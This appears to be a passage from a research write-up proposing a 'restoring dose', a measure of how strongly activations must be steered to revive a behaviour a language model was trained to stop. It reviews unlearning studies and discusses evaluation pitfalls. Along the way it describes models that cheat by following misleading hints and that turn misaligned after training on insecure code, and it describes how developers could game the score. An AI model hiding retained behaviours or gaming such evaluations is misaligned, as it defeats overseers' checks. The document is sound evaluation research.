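Raj's data could support a first attempt. Raj calculated the relative dose, the off-target KL and the benchmark losses for the learned vectors, which all have rank 1. Adding the standard deviation along each vector would only require running the unsteered models. But four models allow only four tests, and all four have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj also kept only settings that met a capability budget, so the benchmark losses cover a narrow range, which might make lost capability look like a worse predictor than it is.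 A unit that did well here would still have to pass the test on a new model family before anyone used it to compare, say, a Llama model with a much larger GPT-OSS model.

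## Which unit could support a graded score of how thoroughly a behavior was removed

Training removes a behavior if the model no longer contains what produced it, and only suppresses the behavior if the model still contains what produced it but no longer shows the behavior in its answers. Suppose a developer trains two models to stop writing French. The first loses the vocabulary and grammar, while the second keeps both but learns to reply in English. The models look the same on an ordinary test, but an activation intervention, an unusual prompt or further training could bring the French back in the second model.

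The simplest way to tell such models apart is to intervene on the activations and see whether the behavior returns. But the result depends on how strong an intervention the evaluator picks. A weak one may fail to revive even a lightly suppressed behavior, and a very strong one may produce behavior the model never had. A graded score avoids this arbitrary choice by measuring how strong the intervention has to be to bring the behavior back. It also shows progress that a yes-or-no test would miss, such as a new training method that raises the required strength from 0.05 to 0.2 but doesn't stop the behavior from returning.

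### Defining the restoring dose

The restoring dose is the smallest intervention that brings the behavior back to a stated rate q:

R(q) = min u(a), over all permitted interventions a with B(a) ≥ q and D(a) ≤ ε

- u(a) is the size of the intervention in the chosen unit.
- B(a) is how often the behavior appears on held-out prompts, which the evaluator did not use to find the intervention.
- D(a) is the loss on ordinary benchmarks, and ε is the capability budget.

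The evaluator also has to state which interventions are allowed, including the layers, token positions, kinds of edit and number of free parameters. For example, suppose the evaluator may add one vector at one layer, and the stated rate is 50%. If the behavior reaches 50% at a relative dose of 0.12 along one direction and 0.08 along another, and no other allowed intervention restores it to 50% at a lower dose, the restoring dose is 0.08.

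### Evidence that suppressed content can return

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether models still hold facts they were trained to forget. They taught Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B invented facts about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions per author. They then trained the models to answer "I don't know" or something similar to questions about two of the authors. When they taught and questioned the Qwen model in English, its score on those questions fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100.

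To reverse the forgetting, the researchers took an earlier copy of the model, which had not yet forgotten anything, and made it forget different authors. They recorded how this changed its activations at each layer, then subtracted that change from the activations of the model they wanted to restore. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Using random vectors of the same length recovered much less.

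The steering vectors came from questions about other authors, so they couldn't have supplied the missing facts. Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength and the number of layers on the forgotten questions, but a few settings can't store the answers to 40 questions. The facts must still have been in the weights. The result may not apply to knowledge from a model's original training, since these facts were simple and came from later fine-tuning.

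The vectors had a relative dose of 0.5 for English and Chinese and 0.8 for the other three languages, applied at the last token in each of three consecutive layers. Xiang and colleagues chose these settings to recover as much as possible, and a smaller intervention might have recovered nearly as much, so these aren't restoring doses. The total dose is also larger than the per-layer figures, because changes at three layers can add up to more than the length of the stream.

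Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, studied suppression by an intervention instead of by training. They fixed the values of some sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model, which made it miss multiple-choice biology questions it had previously answered correctly. Optimizing a separate vector for each suppressed answer, with those features still fixed, restored the correct answer in 90 of 91 cases.

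The 91 cases could come from as few as four questions, because each case is one ordering of a question's four options and a question has 24 orderings. The optimization also targeted the correct option, so it may have pushed the model toward a letter without restoring any knowledge. A control with questions that the model could never answer would help distinguish this effect from restored knowledge, but Cui and colleagues don't report one.

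One experiment came close to measuring a restoring dose. On six of the suppressed answers, vectors of length 2 recovered none, vectors of length 5 recovered four, and vectors of length 10 recovered all six. The dose that restores 50% of answers is therefore between 2 and 5, and the dose that restores 100% is between 5 and 10. These are raw lengths, so we can't compare them with doses in other models without knowing the length of the activations. In a separate test on refusals, vectors of length 40 were only about 5% as long as the activations.

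The refusal tests also show that results depend heavily on what counts as the behavior returning. The model stopped refusing in 23 of 24 cases but gave an answer similar to its original one in only 15. The restoring dose could be much smaller for "stops refusing" than for "gives the original answer".

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, examined suppression in a network small enough to trace completely. The network is an autoencoder, not a language model, and it compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop outputting one feature, then restored one bias, a constant added before the output, to its value before suppression. They measured recovery by how often the output was higher for an input with the feature than for one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring the bias raised this from 0.505 to 0.815.

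Restoring the bias worked when the suppression could change only the output stage. When the training could also change the internal representation, restoring the bias left detection at 0.501, which looks like complete removal, but a more flexible classifier trained on the four internal numbers reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. So there are degrees between suppression and removal, and an intervention such as restoring the bias can fail even though some of the information remains.

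He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how much further training it takes to bring a behavior back. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on good answers reduced the rate to 3.83%. When they trained the model on insecure code again, the rate rose to 7.21% after 2,000 examples and 14.82% after 18,000. With their own method, which also trains the model to recover from partly written bad answers, the rate stayed below 2% throughout.

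He and colleagues' method wasn't always more durable than ordinary fine-tuning. They also trained models to cheat by following hints that pointed to wrong answers. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning withstood 2,000 further examples of cheating better than their method did.

| Study | Suppression by | Size of the restoring change |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Training | Relative dose, tuned for the most recovery |
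| Cui and colleagues | Holding features fixed | Mainly raw vector length |
| Samanta and colleagues | Training | None, but only one bias changes |
| He and colleagues | Training | Number of further training examples |

None of these studies reports a restoring dose in a unit that is comparable across studies. They show that suppressed content often returns, but not which suppression was most thorough.

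### Existing scores

No published score seems to be based on the smallest intervention that restores a behavior, but some recent measures are similar. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) introduces the Unlearning Depth Score, which measures how much forgotten knowledge one can recover by copying activations from one model into another. Its standard for successful forgetting is a model trained without the data to be forgotten. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) defines a Recovery Rate, the share of forgotten knowledge that returns after an attack, such as sampling many answers instead of taking only the most likely one.

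Both scores measure how much of the behavior returns under a fixed recovery method. A restoring dose instead measures the strength needed to bring back a fixed amount. Suppose two models each regain 90% of their lost answers at a relative dose of 0.5, but at 0.05 one regains 80% and the other regains none. The behavior is much less thoroughly suppressed in the model that regains 80%, but a recovery rate measured only at 0.5 is the same for both.

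One can also score a model without intervening on it. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught made-up facts to nine small language models, tried several ways of making them forget, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting models and reference models trained without those facts. The divergence was about 2 to 4 for methods that move a model back toward its state before it learned the facts, and about 5 to 7 for methods that mainly make the answers less likely.

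This distance doesn't reliably detect remaining knowledge. When Yang and Yeung measured it with the wordings used in training, some models scored as adequate even though they still knew the facts when these were worded differently. Their prediction error on reworded facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned. A test for a restoring dose should therefore include reworded prompts too, because an intervention may bring back the facts in one wording at a much lower dose than in another.

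### Obstacles to measuring a restoring dose

*A search can miss the smallest intervention.* An evaluator who tries ten directions and finds a dose of 0.20 might find one of 0.08 after trying a thousand. The measured dose is therefore an upper limit on the smallest effective dose. Developers have a reason to search less, because a larger measured dose makes their training look more thorough.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by fixing the number of trials in advance and reporting how the dose fell as the search progressed. Testing the search on a case with a known solution would also help. For example, the evaluator could suppress a behavior by subtracting a fixed vector with a relative dose of 0.05 at one layer. Adding the vector back at the same place restores the behavior completely, so a good search should find a dose of 0.05 or less. If the smallest dose it finds is 0.15, its results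 for other models are probably too high too.

*A strong enough vector can implant a behavior.* Tarasov and colleagues showed that a single optimized vector can make a model recite over a thousand tokens, so if a vector brings a behavior back, that doesn't prove the weights still contained it. Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by building their vectors from different authors than the ones they tested. That works for facts, because knowledge of one author doesn't supply the answers about another. It's harder for a general tendency such as flattery, because a vector built from examples of flattery would probably make almost any model flatter more.

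An evaluator can apply the same search to a model that never had the behavior. If restoring flattery takes the same dose as creating it in that model, the search provides no evidence that any of the original behavior remained.

The evaluator should also check that the behavior appears only where it belongs. Samanta and colleagues tried increasing their network's output by ignoring the sign of an internal score. The suppressed feature seemed to return, but the output was usually larger when the feature was absent, and detection fell to 0.159, far below chance. Similarly, a vector that makes a model name a forgotten author in reply to every question hasn't restored its knowledge of that author.

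*Damage can end the search too early.* If the model exceeds its capability budget at a relative dose of 0.30 and the behavior still hasn't returned, the evaluator knows only that the required dose is above 0.30 for the directions tried. The results of He and colleagues give similar bounds, measured in training examples. If the stated rate is 7%, the dose is at most 2,000 examples after ordinary fine-tuning and above 18,000, the largest number they tried, after their own method. Their method therefore lasted at least nine times as long, but the upper limit is unknown.

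*A large dose can reflect a strong block instead of removal.* Yang and Yeung built an adversarial case in which a model keeps its knowledge, but 10 is subtracted from the scores of the answers it was supposed to forget, just before the softmax. In 12 of 45 cases, this passed every test that ran the model without training it further. Suppose the right answer originally led its nearest rival by 6 points. Subtracting 10 leaves it 4 behind, so an intervention has to raise its score by a little over 4 to restore it. Subtracting 20 leaves it 14 behind, which more than triples the restoring dose, even though the model has lost no knowledge in either case.

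The restoring dose is still defensible when a block sits in the middle of the model, because the search covers many layers and directions and can often go around it. This defense doesn't work for a block at the very end, because every route to the answer passes through it.

Models can also recover from steering while it continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that drift off course under steering, then explicitly restart their answer and correct it. Switching off the internal features associated with this recovery reduced the restarts by 25%. If an evaluator scores only final answers, a model that corrects itself will have a larger restoring dose even if the suppressed behavior returned in its first attempt. Scoring the first attempt and the final answer separately would identify these cases.

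### A ratio and its dependence on the unit

One could address the implanting problem with the following score, which is an illustration and not a published measure:

score = restoring dose in the suppressed model / inducing dose in a matched model

The inducing dose is the smallest intervention that creates the same behavior, at the same rate, in a model that never had it. That model should otherwise be as similar as possible to the suppressed one, and the evaluator should search equally hard for the smallest intervention in both. A score near 0 means that the behavior is far easier to restore than to create, so much of it was probably still there. A score of 1 means that the behavior is as hard to produce in the suppressed model as in one that never had it.

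Suppose the behavior returns at a relative dose of 0.08 in the suppressed model and takes a relative dose of 0.40 to create in the matched one. The score is 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. But off-target KL grows with the square of the dose when the dose is small. If both models' outputs are equally sensitive to the vectors, the score in KL is 0.2², or 0.04, which makes the removal look one-fifth as thorough even though the vectors are the same.

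The answer changes again with the other units. In the table, both streams have length 50, so the vectors have lengths 4 and 20. The activations' standard deviation along the vector is 1 in the suppressed model and 2 in the matched one, and the sensitivity vᵀFv is 0.001 in both.

| Unit | Suppressed model | Matched model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative dose | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviations | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
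| Rank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off-target KL | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Square root of off-target KL | 0.089 | 0.447 | 0.2 |
| Benchmark points lost | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |

A score made by dividing one dose by another still depends on the unit of dose. The same removal looks complete when measured by rank and barely started when measured by KL. Standard deviations give a higher score than relative dose only because the suppressed model's activations vary less along the vector, which the suppression itself may have caused. Using the same standard deviation for both models would bring that score back down to 0.2.

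The obvious fix for KL is to take its square root, which is roughly proportional to strength for weak interventions. In the table, this makes the KL score agree with relative dose. If the suppressed model were four times as sensitive to its vector, the score would be 0.16 using KL and 0.4 using its square root. This effect of sensitivity on the score is legitimate, because the vector would disturb the suppressed model's other predictions more.

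Taking the square root of KL doesn't work for strong interventions, and creating a behavior from nothing may well take a strong one. In the earlier example with "yes" and "no", lowering the score of "yes" by 5 gave a divergence of 2.26, and lowering it by 20 gave 15.7. The ratio of strengths is 0.25, but the ratio of square roots is 0.38. If both interventions are so strong that KL has leveled off, the ratio of square roots approaches 1 whatever their strengths. An evaluator who uses the square root should therefore check that it still rises in proportion to strength for both interventions.

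The evaluator has to run a separate search for each unit rather than convert a finished result from one unit to another, because the smallest intervention in one unit may not be the smallest in another. Suppose one vector restores the behavior at a relative dose of 0.08 with an off-target KL of 0.03, and another needs a relative dose of 0.12 but has a KL of only 0.01. The first vector has the smaller relative dose, but converting its result to KL would give 0.03, when the second vector restores the behavior at 0.01.

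To get a matched model for a set of facts, a developer can repeat the training without them, as Yang and Yeung did with small models. But this is expensive for a large model, and for a tendency such as flattery, it's unclear which data to leave out. Retraining is also noisy. When Yang and Yeung repeated it on the same data, the prediction error on individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. If such noise moved the inducing dose in the example between 0.32 and 0.48, the score would range from 0.25 to 0.17.

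Some behaviors can't be created within any reasonable capability budget. For example, a single constant vector probably can't teach French to a model that has never seen it. If the search in the matched model ends at a relative dose of 0.60 without success, the score is below 0.08/0.60, or about 0.13, for the interventions tried. If the search fails in the suppressed model but succeeds in the matched one, the score has only a lower limit. If both searches fail, the score can't be calculated.

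The score can also exceed 1. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples, which raised its rate of following misleading hints from 26.1% to 70.3%. After ordinary fine-tuning had cut the rate to 5.9%, training on another 2,000 examples raised it only to 35.5%. The suppressed model was apparently harder to teach than the original, although other training settings may have differed. A score above 1 suggests that the fine-tuning built up resistance to learning the behavior again, but it isn't evidence that the fine-tuning removed any of the behavior.

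### Choosing between the five units

Rescaling the steering vector doesn't change any of the five units, but they differ on the other requirements. The table uses the weak reading of comparability, which only requires the calculation to make sense in every model, because no unit has yet passed the strong reading.

| Unit | Comparable between models | Covers additions, removals and rotations | Grows with strength | Independent of the target behavior |
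|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative dose | Yes | Yes, as displacement | Yes | Yes |
| Natural variation | With a shared reference | Yes, as Mahalanobis distance | Yes | No, since suppression can change the scale |
| Rank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Off-target KL | With shared prompts | Yes | Until it levels off | Yes, with unrelated prompts |
| Lost capability | With shared benchmarks | Yes | Not reliably for small losses | Yes, if no benchmark tests the behavior |

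Rank alone can't support a graded score, because one direction is so often enough that most behaviors would get the same score. Lost capability is too noisy a measure for small interventions, which are the ones that reveal shallow suppression. Using natural variation as the unit requires a scale measured before the suppression, which outside evaluators may not have.

That leaves relative dose and off-target KL. Relative dose seems better for the main number because it needs no reference prompts and doesn't level off. It ignores direction, but that matters less here than elsewhere because the search already looks for the most effective direction. Taking the ratio of the two models' doses also cancels some differences between layers. If one layer is three times as responsive as another in both models, the doses might be 0.08 and 0.40 at the first layer and 0.24 and 1.20 at the second, but the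 score is 0.2 at both.

The differences don't cancel if suppression changed how a layer responds. Xiang and colleagues found that forgetting mainly altered the later layers of their models and left the early and middle ones largely intact. The same behavior could therefore look thoroughly removed at a late layer but only lightly suppressed at an earlier one. The score should use the lowest dose at any permitted layer in each model, even if that layer differs between models.

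The best argument for publishing one number is that it's harder to manipulate after the fact. A developer with six results between 0.04 and 1 can advertise the most flattering one, but not if an evaluator names the unit, the search and the stated rate in advance. A company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator comparing two training methods, also needs a way to rank the results, and five columns of figures may not provide one.

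A profile of several numbers is useful because equal doses can describe very different situations. Suppose two suppressed models both have a restoring dose of 0.08. In one, a simple difference-of-means vector restores the behavior with no loss on benchmarks. In the other, restoring the behavior takes a vector with 4,096 freely optimized numbers and lowers the benchmark score by 15 points. The first result is strong evidence of thin suppression. In the second, the vector may have supplied part of the behavior, and the damage makes the restored model less useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. Developers could also train against a single number, raising the restoring dose by strengthening a block at the output, as in the example of subtracting 20 instead of 10.

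For now, a profile is easier to justify than a single score, because nobody has shown that any one unit predicts effects in new models. An evaluator can still choose a main number in advance. The profile could give the restoring dose and the ratio in relative dose, then the smallest off-target KL from a separate search. Each result should include the intervention's rank and free parameters, its benchmark losses and the number of trials in the search. The evaluator should also mark every dose as measured or as a limit, because "0.30" and "above 0.30" may describe very different models.
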